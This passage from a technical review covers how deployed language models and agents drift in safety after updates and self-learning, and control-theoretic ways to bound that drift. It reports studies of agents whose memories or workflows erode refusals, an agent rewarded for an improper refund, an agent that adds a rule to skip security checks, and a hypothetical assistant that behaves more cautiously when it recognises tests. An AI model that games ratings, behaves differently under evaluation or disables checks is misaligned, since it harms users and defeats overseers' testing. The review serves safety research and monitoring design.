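*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a small neural network as the gambler. The network learns from earlier answers how to bet on differences between two models' behaviour scores, such as ratings of how toxic their answers are. The tester can also set a tolerance, which reduces the winnings on every bet so that small differences don't trigger an alarm. With no tolerance and a 5 per cent limit on false alarms, the test detected models whose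 safety training the researchers had removed, often within a few hundred prompts. It detected the altered versions of Llama 3 closest to the original almost 80 per cent of the time within 2,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent. Removing safety training is a more drastic change than most updates, so a routine regression would probably take more prompts to detect.

These anytime-valid tests suit comparing a new version with the old one because the tester can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They are less suited to monitoring a service for years, because the gambler's money tends to shrink while nothing is wrong and first has to recover after a change. CUSUM responds faster to a late change because its sum never falls below zero, but it will eventually give a false alarm on an unchanged service. Both methods detect only changes in the behaviour that the scorer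 measures.

### Rolling back

When an alarm proves to be real, the operator can switch users back to the old version. This is quick only if the old version is still installed and has capacity for all the traffic. The operator should also restore the old version's whole configuration, not only its weights.

An operator might also send only the riskiest requests back to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that could identify, without knowing the right answer, which questions the old version got right but the new one would get wrong. They tried signals such as the new model's confidence and the difference between the two models' predictions, but none was best for every task or every update. They demonstrated a simple version of this fallback on open-weight models, for correctness, not safety.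 A developer would have to find out which signal works for refusals, and perhaps do so again after each update.

The old version is not always safer than the update. Zhang and colleagues note that it passes a comparison with itself by definition, but attackers may have found a new way around its refusals since its release. If the update fixed that weakness, rolling back would reintroduce it, so the operator may instead have to restrict a feature until a corrected update is ready.

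Rolling back an update stops further harm from the new version but doesn't undo what it has already done. A rollback can't recall a sent email, restore a deleted file that has no backup or make a user forget instructions for a poison. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people who downloaded them can keep using them. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that an attack that makes a chatbot write misleading text can make an agent with tools take irreversible actions. Notes that the new version saved in its memory of a user also remain after a rollback, and the old version will read them unless the operator removes them.

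The permanent damage depends on how many people had the new version and for how long. Suppose an updated agent wrongly deletes files in one session in 1,000, the product has 100,000 sessions a day, and the team needs three days to notice the fault and roll back. After a full release, 300 sessions end in lost files. A canary release to 1 per cent of sessions would reduce that to 3, though the team might take longer to notice a fault that appears only once a day. Early in a release, the operator can reduce the damage further by holding outgoing emails for a few minutes, moving deleted files to a recoverable folder and asking a person to approve payments.

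## Feedback loops and systems that learn in use

A deployed system can change because of its own use as well as its developer's decisions. Its answers influence what users believe, ask for and reward. Data from their reactions then shape the next version, which influences users in turn. The thumbs-up ratings used in OpenAI's GPT-4o update were part of such a loop. Comparing two versions on the same requests can't measure the whole effect, because the system helps produce the requests and ratings that later versions learn from.

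### Three speeds

The fastest loop runs within one conversation or task, where everything written so far is input for the next answer. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that with simulated hostile users, the share of safe responses fell from nearly all at the start to about 45 per cent by depth 11. The assistant's answers did not become safer again when the users' messages later became less openly harmful, so the latest message alone can't explain the decline, although the paper doesn't attribute it to the accumulated text alone either. Changes made by this loop end with the conversation. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that a model may improve an answer while the user's correction is in its context, but loses the improvement once the correction is gone.

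The second loop runs through stored memory and tools. An agent saves notes, procedures or small programs and reuses them in later tasks. Its weights stay fixed, but its configuration changes with every item it saves. Each item affects the agent until someone deletes it, or longer if the agent has already built other items from it.

The slowest loop is retraining, in which developers use logs and ratings to update the model's weights. They usually do this in separate releases, which gives them time to test each one.

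### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed the mathematical theory of this slowest loop in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's next model then learns from defaults that the previous one helped to cause.

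Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from deploying it. In each round, the developer chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss $\ell$ on the data that the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own data gives the same model back. Three quantities determine whether Perdomo and colleagues can guarantee that retraining reaches such a point:

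- The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters move by a distance $d$, the data shift by at most $\varepsilon d$. The measure of this shift is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- The *smoothness* $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.
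- The *strong convexity* $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. With a large $\gamma$, the loss is a steep-sided bowl whose lowest point is hard to move.

Suppose that two models are a distance $d$ apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slopes of their training losses differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. In a bowl with curvature of at least $\gamma$, this moves the lowest point by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most

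$$q = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma},$$

which is the *contraction factor*. If $q$ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. If $q$ is 1 or more, it can fail to converge, but it doesn't have to, because $q$ is only an upper limit.

In a linear example with $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 2$, every round multiplies the deviation from the stable point by exactly $q$. With a sensitivity of 0.5, $q$ is 0.75, and ten rounds cut the deviation to $0.75^{10}$, or about 6 per cent, of its original size. With a sensitivity of 0.8, $q$ is 1.2, and ten rounds multiply the deviation by $1.2^{10}$, or about six. The deviation can therefore grow instead of shrinking if users react somewhat more strongly to the model.

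Retraining can also make a model swing back and forth. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between the two predictions forever. A safety filter could do the same. A strict filter drives attackers away, so the next training set contains few attacks, the retrained filter is lax, and the attackers return. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems if the developer also trains on data from earlier rounds. In the filter example, the older data would still contain the attacks.

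### Stable but unsafe

A stable model can still be unsafe. Suppose that a system's failure rate after each round of retraining is 2 percentage points plus 0.75 times the rate before it:

$$u_{t+1} = 2\% + 0.75\,u_t.$$

The contraction factor is 0.75, well below 1, but the stable point is a failure rate of 8 per cent. A system that starts at 1 per cent reaches 2.8 per cent after one round, passes 5 per cent in the third and is at 7.6 per cent after ten. Each increase is smaller than the last, which might reassure a team watching the chart even though the failure rate is approaching eight times its original level.

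A stable model also doesn't necessarily have the lowest loss of all the models the developer could deploy. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The chance of heads is one half plus or minus $\mu + \varepsilon\theta$, where $\theta$ is the strength of the prediction. The stable prediction is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, but the prediction with the lowest loss is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. The stronger prediction has a lower loss because it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. A model that influences people could likewise reduce its loss by making them more predictable, which is not a safety goal.

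The convergence proof doesn't carry over to large neural networks for several reasons. Their loss is not strongly convex in the weights, since swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the behaviour, which gives the loss many equally low points. Developers also stop training well before they reach an exact minimum. The proof assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, but users learn and attackers share new tricks. With a finite sample, the amount of data required grows exponentially with the data's dimension.

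*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) removes one mismatch by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, so two sets of weights with identical behaviour produce the same data. A chatbot developer would still need to know how sensitive users are to changes in the model's outputs. The developer could test for contraction by running the loop from two slightly different models and checking whether they grow more alike, but the result would hold only for the simulated users in the experiment.

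### When a model learns from its users

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers what would happen if retraining became continuous. In *continual learning*, a model's weights change while it is serving users. Evaluation results would gradually become outdated, with no obvious point at which the model became a new version and needed a new test.

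The essay follows an imaginary coding assistant through three changes. The assistant learns about software exploits from legitimate security researchers. It comes to recognise tests and behaves more cautiously in them than in ordinary use. It also refuses less often. Users occasionally object to a refusal, for instance by saying that they test security for a living, and some of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it learns that giving in usually satisfies them, and after thousands of conversations it refuses fewer harmful requests, even though nobody has attacked it.

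This account of refusal erosion is a hypothesis, and the essay offers no data for it. The mechanism is plausible, partly because satisfaction doesn't indicate whether a user is honest. If 98 of every 100 people who push back are honest, giving in pleases all 100, including the two who are dishonest.

Later work supports parts of the scenario. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model's weights directly on users' follow-up messages and acknowledges that the method does not by itself separate benign signals from adversarial ones. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) finds that later training easily overwrites stock refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that", and proposes teaching refusals in wording closer to the model's ordinary language. Neither paper shows that user pushback weakens refusals. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of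 one model on the same logs, with and without the conversations in which users push back, and measure how often each copy refuses unseen harmful requests after each round of training.

The essay distinguishes sharply between weights and memory, because an operator can delete a harmful document but nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a good reason to prefer memory, but frozen weights don't guarantee that an evaluation stays valid. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), still describes the weights of deployed models as largely static, yet several experiments in this field found large losses of safety in agents whose weights never changed.

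### Agents that change themselves

Chen and colleagues call an agent *self-evolving* if it uses its own experience to update something it will reuse, such as its weights, memory, tools or workflow. They conclude from the literature that harmless information can become dangerous when an agent reuses it more widely than is appropriate.

Three papers measured such effects. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) coined the term *misevolution* for self-improvement that leads to harmful results. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents whose memories came only from harmless tasks. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) compared personal assistants that could update themselves with paired assistants that could not.

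| What changed | Learning period | Safety measure | Without learning | With learning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a Qwen3-Coder-480B agent | 3 rounds of software tasks | Refuses to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Workflow of a Qwen2.5-72B agent | 20 rounds of optimisation | Refuses to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | Shao and colleagues |
| Memory of a GPT-4o web agent | A fixed set of harmless web tasks | Carries out harmful browser tasks | 37% | 50% | Zhao and colleagues |
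| Memory of a Claude Sonnet 4.5 web agent | The same | The same | 17% | 23% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Instructions, memory or tools of three models' agents | 5 tasks per sequence | Breaks a safety rule in a later task | 24.3% | 32.2% | Das and colleagues |

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of harmful tasks, and in all 21 combinations the models completed more of the tasks when they had memories gathered during use. To check whether longer prompts caused the increase, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38 per cent of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 37 per cent originally and 51 per cent with the memories. The increase therefore came from the content of the memories, which described how to get things done and gave no examples of when to stop.

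Part of the increase came from greater competence rather than less caution. Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that, for Claude on household tasks, 39 per cent occurred mainly because the memories corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete tasks it had previously botched. These cases are just as harmful, but training the agent to refuse more firmly might be a better remedy than removing the memories. Storing memories of refusals held down the success rate of harmful tasks but also led to more failures on harmless ones.

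The optimised workflow rarely refused because it made three separate attempts at each coding task and chose the best, and the selection step tended to pick the most detailed solution, even when it was harmful. If each attempt independently refuses with probability 0.363 and the workflow refuses only when all three do, the refusal rate should be $0.363^3$, or 4.8 per cent, close to the 5.6 per cent that Shao and colleagues measured. Attempts at the same request are not independent, so the close match is partly luck. Still, no model had become less likely to refuse, and a review of the workflow's individual steps would probably have found nothing wrong.

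To test how agents reuse tools they have made, Shao and colleagues gave them 25 pairs of tasks in which a program written for the first task could be dangerous in the second. Eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. This figure measures how often agents carelessly reuse their own code in situations designed to make that dangerous, but it doesn't compare them with agents that made no tools.

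In Das and colleagues' most striking result, the self-updating assistants had 316 safety failures in 720 tests and the fixed ones had none. This result comes from a search in which a program rewrote each task up to five times to find versions that only the self-updating assistant failed. The table uses all 3,435 versions tried in the search. The self-updating assistant alone failed on 514 of them and the fixed one alone on 242, a difference far larger than chance would explain. But because the program was searching for this contrast throughout, even these figures don't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. Kimi K2.5, one of the language models tested, also did all the judging.

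The decline followed a different course in different experiments:

- When Shao and colleagues let two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models train themselves on their own coding problems for 200 steps, testing every ten, safety declined gradually.
- In Zhao and colleagues' household tests, the success rate of harmful tasks jumped early, levelled off and never returned to its starting point. Longer runs of about 800 steps brought further losses.
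- A customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' study was stable for 50 rounds and suddenly collapsed by round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, from which it concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

The service agent is the closest of these to the Oxford scenario, because a customer's pushback and approval changed its later behaviour. But the change was in its memory, and the researchers used only ten test questions at each checkpoint.

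Attempts to repair the damage have only partly worked. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an agent that rewrites its own improvement procedure. Some of the agent's practice tasks used web certificates that failed the normal security check, so it added a standing instruction to skip the check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on a clean set of tasks.

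### Testing a trajectory

An evaluation of a learning system has to follow the sequence of configurations that the system passes through. The simplest design, used by Das and colleagues, gives two copies of the system the same tasks but lets only one learn. The fixed copy shows how many failures would have happened without learning.

At each checkpoint, the evaluator saves the complete configuration, including memory and tools, runs the safety tests on a copy and then discards the copy. A live system could store the tests or train on them, and so learn to pass them. The Oxford essay raises this objection to simply testing all the time. Das and colleagues switched learning off during safety tests and never showed the agent its safety scores. As with ordinary updates, the evaluator should keep some test items unused until the end. The tests also need to include harmless requests, or an agent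 that has learned to refuse everything will look like a success.

Checkpoints should depend on the number of updates rather than elapsed time, because a heavily used agent may change more in a day than a rarely used one does in a month. Testing every ten rounds could have left the service agent in use for almost ten rounds after it collapsed. An extra test makes sense after unusual events, such as an agent receiving a high rating for breaking a rule. *MemEvoBench* (2026) stores an agent's answer after each of three rounds of related questions to test whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

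A single run can easily miss a sudden collapse. If one run in ten leads to a collapse on average, 20 runs have an 88 per cent chance of revealing it, and it takes 29 to reach 95 per cent. The runs should start from the same configuration but vary the order of the tasks, the users' reactions and the random choices. The evaluator should report each run's highest failure rate and the share of runs that ever exceeded the limit, because an average can hide a collapse. If 19 runs end with a failure rate of 1 per cent and one ends at 60 per cent, the average is only 4 per cent.

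It's hard to compare how long different studies ran. Pu and colleagues list horizons of 15 self-edits, 20 or 40 rounds of experience, two training cycles and 100 search iterations, and warn that these are different units. Anyone who claims that an agent stayed safe for 20 rounds therefore has to specify what happened in a round. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent resumes learning. After deleting a bad memory, the evaluator should let the agent keep learning and then test it again.

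Products with personal memory are also harder to evaluate because each user's copy changes differently with use. One release can become millions of configurations, so evaluators can test only a sample, for instance by simulating users with different habits and long histories.

### Drift limits and checks inside the model

The Oxford essay proposes keeping a learning model within some measurable distance of the state that evaluators tested, and retesting it automatically if it moves further away. Such a limit would catch drift after it happened, whereas a control-theoretic guarantee would keep the system inside a safe set. The harder problem is choosing how to measure that distance. The weights did not change in any of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, yet GPT-4o carried out 13 percentage points more of the harmful browser tasks.

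A distance between outputs is better in theory. The *total variation distance* (TV) between two systems on a given request is the largest difference in the probabilities that they assign to any set of answers. The harmful answers are one such set. Averaged over a fixed population of requests, the distance therefore limits the change in the failure rate:

$$|F(B) - F(A)| \le \mathrm{TV}(A,B).$$

If the average distance is below 1 per cent, the failure rate can't have risen by more than 1 percentage point. But keeping a failure rate below one in 10,000 would require a distance below 0.01 per cent, and estimating a distance that small is impractical for long answers. The feedback loop also changes the population of requests. In practice, a drift limit would have to rely on failure rates and flips in held-out tests, so it would cover only the behaviour in those tests.

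Other proposals control how a system accepts updates. Pu and colleagues describe PACE, which limits the chance of wrongly accepting a candidate after repeated testing, and SGM, which divides an allowance for errors among successive updates. With a total allowance of 5 per cent, for example, each of ten updates could have a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly passing. Both methods depend on valid tests. If the tests don't measure privacy, either method could accept an update that leaks private data.

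The Oxford essay also suggests checking the mechanisms inside the model that produce refusals. Once researchers had identified the relevant parts of the network, a program could inspect them after every batch of updates. This might cost less than rerunning thousands of prompts and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. The essay acknowledges that current methods describe a fixed model and that there are no mature tools for tracking these parts through training.

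Some earlier results make checking known mechanisms look harder still. Yu and colleagues found that one checkpoint can contain several different sets of neurons that each produce refusals, so a check that detects damage to one set may raise a false alarm. In agents with fixed weights, memory changes what the agent does while every mechanism stays intact, so the check would miss the change. The checking tool can also go out of date. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) points out that safety classifiers built on a model's internal representations typically assume that these stay stable across updates. For now, a change in a known mechanism is best used as a reason to run behavioural tests early.

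Monitoring an agent's written reasoning is closer to practical use. Das and colleagues built a monitor that caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs from Kimi K2.5 and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of the failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent of those caused by changed tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless while the tool it calls causes the harm. In one case, an assistant had written a tool that removed private details only on request instead of by default. An operator can catch such a fault by reviewing the tool's code before allowing the agent to reuse it.

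The essay's last technical proposal is to separate the stable parts that hold the safety behaviour from the parts that learn. *LiSA* (2026) does something similar for a filter. The base filter stays fixed, and users' corrections go into a memory that the operator refreshes periodically. Clearing the memory restores the original filter, which is much easier than undoing a change to the weights. But the filter's decisions depend on both the base and the memory, so the operator still has to test them together after every refresh.

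## Guarantees from control theory that survive an update

Unlike a drift limit, a guarantee from control theory restricts each step in advance so that a system that was safe before the step is still safe after it. The step could be an update to the model, a layer of computation while the model writes an answer, or an action by an agent. The guarantee's usefulness depends on which of these it restricts.

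### Safe sets and barriers

Let $x$ be the state of the system, and choose a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it isn't. The safe set is then

$$C = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}.$$

If the failure rate $F$ must not exceed 5 per cent, a natural choice is $h = 5\% - F$, the headroom left before the limit. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, equate safety with *forward invariance*, which means that every trajectory that starts in the safe set stays there. For a system that changes in steps, it is enough that each step satisfies

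$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

Engineers call $h$ a *barrier function* if the controller can always find a step that meets a condition such as using at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining headroom. If every step meets this condition, then after $t$ steps $h$ is at least $(1-\alpha)^t$ times its starting value, so it can't become negative if it started at zero or above. With $\alpha = 1$, a single step may use all the headroom, and a smaller $\alpha$ slows the approach to the limit.

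Suppose a system fails on 1 per cent of requests, the limit is 5 per cent and $\alpha$ is 0.25. The headroom is 4 percentage points, so the first update may add up to 1 point to the failure rate. If it adds the full point, 3 points remain, so the second update may add up to 0.75.

| After update | Highest rate under the barrier rule | Highest rate if every update may add 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
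| 2 | 2.75% | 3% |
| 3 | 3.31% | 4% |
| 4 | 3.73% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.05% | 6% |
| 10 | 4.77% | 11% |

The fixed allowance lets the rate pass the limit at the fifth update, which is how bio-creep happens, but the barrier rule never does. Its ceilings depend on the current rate, so an improvement leaves more room for later increases. If the third update lowered the rate from 2.75 to 1.5 per cent, the fourth could raise it to 2.375 per cent. A developer who finds no acceptable update can always keep the current version, which satisfies the rule as long as nothing else changes.

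### When the measurement is wrong

The developer applies the rule to an estimate of the failure rate, since nobody knows the true rate. If the estimates can be up to half a percentage point too low, then by the eighth update the rule would allow a measured rate of 4.6 per cent, and the true rate could be 5.1 per cent.

The remedy is to apply the rule to an upper confidence limit. If the measured rate is 1 per cent and the upper limit 1.5 per cent, the headroom is only 3.5 points. The next version's upper limit may then be at most 2.375 per cent, so its measured rate may be at most 1.875 per cent if the gap between the two is again half a point. The true rate stays below 5 per cent as long as every upper limit is correct, but with ten independent tests at 95 per cent confidence, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. The developer can divide a total allowed chance of error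 among the releases, as in the SGM method, but this raises the upper limits and leaves less headroom.

Near the limit, the permitted rises also become too small to measure. The rule allows the tenth update in the table to add only 0.075 points. With 10,000 prompts and a flip rate of 2.4 per cent, chance typically moves the measured difference by about 0.15 points, so the rule would reject nearly a third of the updates that leave the true rate unchanged.

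### Stability and observability

To prove that a system is stable, control theorists look for a *Lyapunov function* $V$, which is zero at the intended resting point, positive everywhere else and never increases as the system runs. The height of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction behaves roughly like this. A system with such a function stays near the resting point if it starts near it, and settles there if $V$ keeps falling towards zero.

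The earlier retraining example, which settled at a failure rate of 8 per cent, was stable but unsafe. The distance from 8 per cent is a valid Lyapunov function for it, because every round reduces that distance. The barrier rule would have rejected the first round, which raised the rate from 1 to 2.75 per cent when the ceiling was 2. A system can also be safe but unstable, such as a service whose failure rate keeps wandering between 1 and 4 per cent without ever exceeding the limit.

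A system is *observable* if its inputs and outputs over time are enough to work out its state. The thermostat in a heated room measures only the temperature of the air, but an engineer who knows how much heat went in can infer the walls' temperature from how quickly the air cools. Without observability, a controller may be unable to tell a safe state from an unsafe one.

### A certified region of weights

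One way to guarantee that updates are acceptable is to prove that a whole region of weights is acceptable and keep every future update inside it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a locally invariant domain. They look for the largest one, because a larger region leaves more room to learn. Searching over regions of every shape is intractable, so they mostly use boxes, which give each weight its own interval of allowed values.

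A small filter might give a particular request the score $w_1 + 2w_2$ and block it if the score exceeds 1. Both weights are currently 1, so the score is 3. If $w_1$ may range from 0.6 to 1.4 and $w_2$ from 0.5 to 1.5, the lowest possible score is 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.6, so every filter with weights in these ranges blocks the request. If later training moves $w_1$ to 0.2, the developer sets it back to 0.6, the nearest permitted value.

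For a real network, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They choose a property, such as accuracy on the original task, and the lowest acceptable value.
2. They pass the intervals through the network layer by layer, which gives a worst-case output for each test example. This costs at most four times as much as running the network normally.
3. They enlarge the box by gradient steps, with a penalty that grows while the worst-case average breaks the limit. The search uses a smooth substitute for accuracy.
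4. They certify the finished box with the true accuracy.
5. During later training, they move any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest end.

The guarantee then holds whatever data or training method produced the update. To preserve the guarantees for several tasks, the developer can keep the weights where the tasks' boxes overlap. By the same logic, the certificate would cover a copy with rounded weights if every rounded weight stayed in its interval, but it would not cover rounding during the computation.

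The test examples are only a sample, so the measured worst case has to be better than the limit $\delta$ by some margin. For a failure rate, with $N$ independent examples and a chance $\beta$ of error, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require

$$\hat\phi_N \le \delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

At 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.2 with 10,000. To meet a limit of 5 per cent, the measured worst case can therefore be at most about 1.1 per cent with 1,000 examples, or 3.8 per cent with 10,000. The developer must also keep these examples out of the search for the box, or the certificate will look better than it is.

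The networks in the experiments were small, or the certificate covered only a small part of them.

| Task | Network | Weights with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise handwritten digits, two at a time | Two convolutional layers with 8 channels each, plus one dense layer | The whole network |
| Classify photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection | ResNet18, a standard image network | The classifier on top |
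| Detect hate speech in one dataset, then in five others | Text-embedding models from five providers | One linear layer |
| Judge the sentiment of reviews in English, then of text in several languages | Text-embedding models | One linear layer |

Accuracy was often close to that of established methods for preventing forgetting, which offer no guarantee, and the certified minimums were high enough to be informative. But a box can be too restrictive for the model to learn a new task. In the hardest digit test, the model reached only 20 per cent accuracy on the second task when the box was computed without extra guidance. The researchers raised this to 73 per cent by using some data from that task to decide which 82.5 per cent of the weights to freeze. Without such data, the best result was 39 per cent. A developer therefore needs some idea of what the next update is for before computing the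 box.

The embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, stayed frozen in both language tasks, so these results don't certify updates to a language model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that the method applies in principle to a network of any size, but acknowledge that the interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider. In a deep network, loose bounds can leave the early layers effectively frozen.

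The method is closer to practical use for a safety filter made of a linear layer on frozen embeddings. An operator could retrain the filter every week and keep a proven minimum accuracy. The proof would no longer apply if the provider changed the embedding model or if requests stopped resembling the certified distribution. Because the proof covers average accuracy, an update inside the box could still replace old failures with more serious ones.

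### A barrier inside the generator

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, apply a barrier while a model is computing its output. They use an idealised transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and treat its depth as time, so each token is a point that moves as it passes through the network. A classifier gives the last token a toxicity score $h_0$. With a threshold $\gamma$, the barrier function is

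$$h = \gamma - h_0.$$

The controller can act directly on only the first token. Its action reaches the last token through attention, the mechanism by which tokens influence one another, so it first affects how fast $h$ changes, and $h$ itself only later. The controller therefore has to act early, as a driver has to brake before reaching a wall.

An earlier filter of this kind required only that $h$ stay non-negative, which let the output hover at the edge of toxicity. Singh and colleagues add a margin $\varepsilon$ and use a *barrier Lyapunov function*, for example

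$$V(h) = \ln\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon},$$

which grows without limit as $h$ falls towards $\varepsilon$. With a margin of 0.1, $V$ is 0.4 when $h$ is 0.3 and 2.4 when $h$ is 0.11. If the filter keeps $V$ finite, $h$ can never reach the margin. At each moment, the filter makes the smallest change to the planned input that satisfies the condition. Singh and colleagues prove that $h$ then never falls below its starting value or a chosen target clearance, whichever is lower.

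The proof assumes that pushes on the first token can move the last one in every direction. At any given state, this is true for almost every set of weights. But the exceptional weights can differ from one state to the next, so the assumption may still fail for a particular model at some of the states it passes through. The developer has to check it for each deployed model by confirming that a certain determinant is non-zero throughout the region where the guarantee is meant to hold. The classifier's score must also have a non-zero slope there. After updating the weights, the developer can reuse the theorem but has to repeat the check.

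Singh and colleagues simulated a model with two tokens and one attention head. They compared their filter with the earlier one in 150 undisturbed trials and in 40 trials at each level of adversarial disturbance to the controller's input.

| Measure | Earlier filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the toxicity limit ($h$) | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Crossed the limit, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
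| Crossed the limit, disturbance of 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Crossed the limit, disturbance of 0.20 | 78% | 65% |
| Control effort (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The extra clearance took 56 times as much control effort, and the simulation used no real text, so it can't show how such large pushes would affect a model's writing. The new filter also broke its margin in 1.3 per cent of the undisturbed trials, although the theorem rules this out. The theorem assumes continuous correction, whereas the program corrected at intervals. Singh and colleagues think this difference is a plausible cause but have not confirmed it. The theory also omits real models' separate layers and their sampling of tokens, and Singh and colleagues claim nothing about deployed language models.

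### A fixed monitor around a changing model

The third route, *runtime assurance*, requires no proof about the model. One example is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s to make it safer to upgrade control software in running systems. A complex controller does the normal work, with a simple, verified controller as a backup. A monitor watches the system's state and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a point from which it could no longer recover. The proof covers the monitor, the backup and the physical system, and it holds whatever the complex controller does, so engineers can replace that controller without a new proof.

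In the hypothetical office assistant, the monitoring team needed 10 minutes to respond, and the assistant had to send no more than 20 messages in that time. A short program in front of the email tool can enforce this limit, with

$$h = 20 - \text{messages sent in the last 10 minutes}.$$

As a fallback, the program holds further messages in a queue. If it checks only once a second and the assistant can send five messages in a second, it has to start queuing at 15 to leave room for five more. A new model, a new prompt or ten parallel tasks can't break the limit, because every message has to pass through the same program.

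The guarantee covers only the number of messages. To stop harmful messages, the monitor would need a learned filter, which nobody can verify in the same way. The proof also assumes that nothing can bypass the monitor, and a similar assumption failed in OpenAI's security test of July 2026. Stopping is not always a safe fallback either. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable, so the engineers have to design and verify a way to finish or reverse the job.

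Kushwaha and Biron describe a related design for learned controllers, called *shields*, which are programs that block or replace unsafe actions. One such method can recognise an unsafe action only if it has prior information about the system. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey language models in physical systems such as power grids and robots. They recommend that the language model adjust goals and settings every few seconds or minutes, while a fast, certified controller keeps the machinery stable and a safety filter checks everything the model sends.

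Du and Chan treat a slow answer from the language model as a delay, a failed call as a lost message that leaves the previous setting in force, and a wrong answer as a disturbance. If the model's setting is off by $\delta$ and the controller's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the setting, the output is off by at most $L\delta$. Du and Chan offer the resulting stability argument as a design template rather than a theorem, and name the lack of formal proofs as the field's central open problem. An update to the language model can change $\delta$, so someone has to measure it again, but a filter that enforces fixed limits on the settings needs no new proof.

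### Perrier's stack and "data control"

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. He says that much of this research consists of observations about particular models, which makes results hard to generalise or compare, and that the field lacks a common map of where each safeguard acts and how safeguards affect one another.

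Perrier's map is a stack of ten layers. From the bottom up, they are hardware, system software, the AI framework, the model's architecture, training, behaviour, the model's internal representations, preferences and rewards, interactions among several agents, and society. A controller in each layer would provide a guarantee that the layer above could rely on.

For example, the serving software could guarantee a limit on how much batching changes the gap between the two most likely tokens. An evaluator testing refusals could then rule out a change in an answer's first token wherever the gap exceeds that limit. Perrier's stack shows where such guarantees would be useful, but engineers still have to prove them.

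His toy model links training and behaviour:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t.$$

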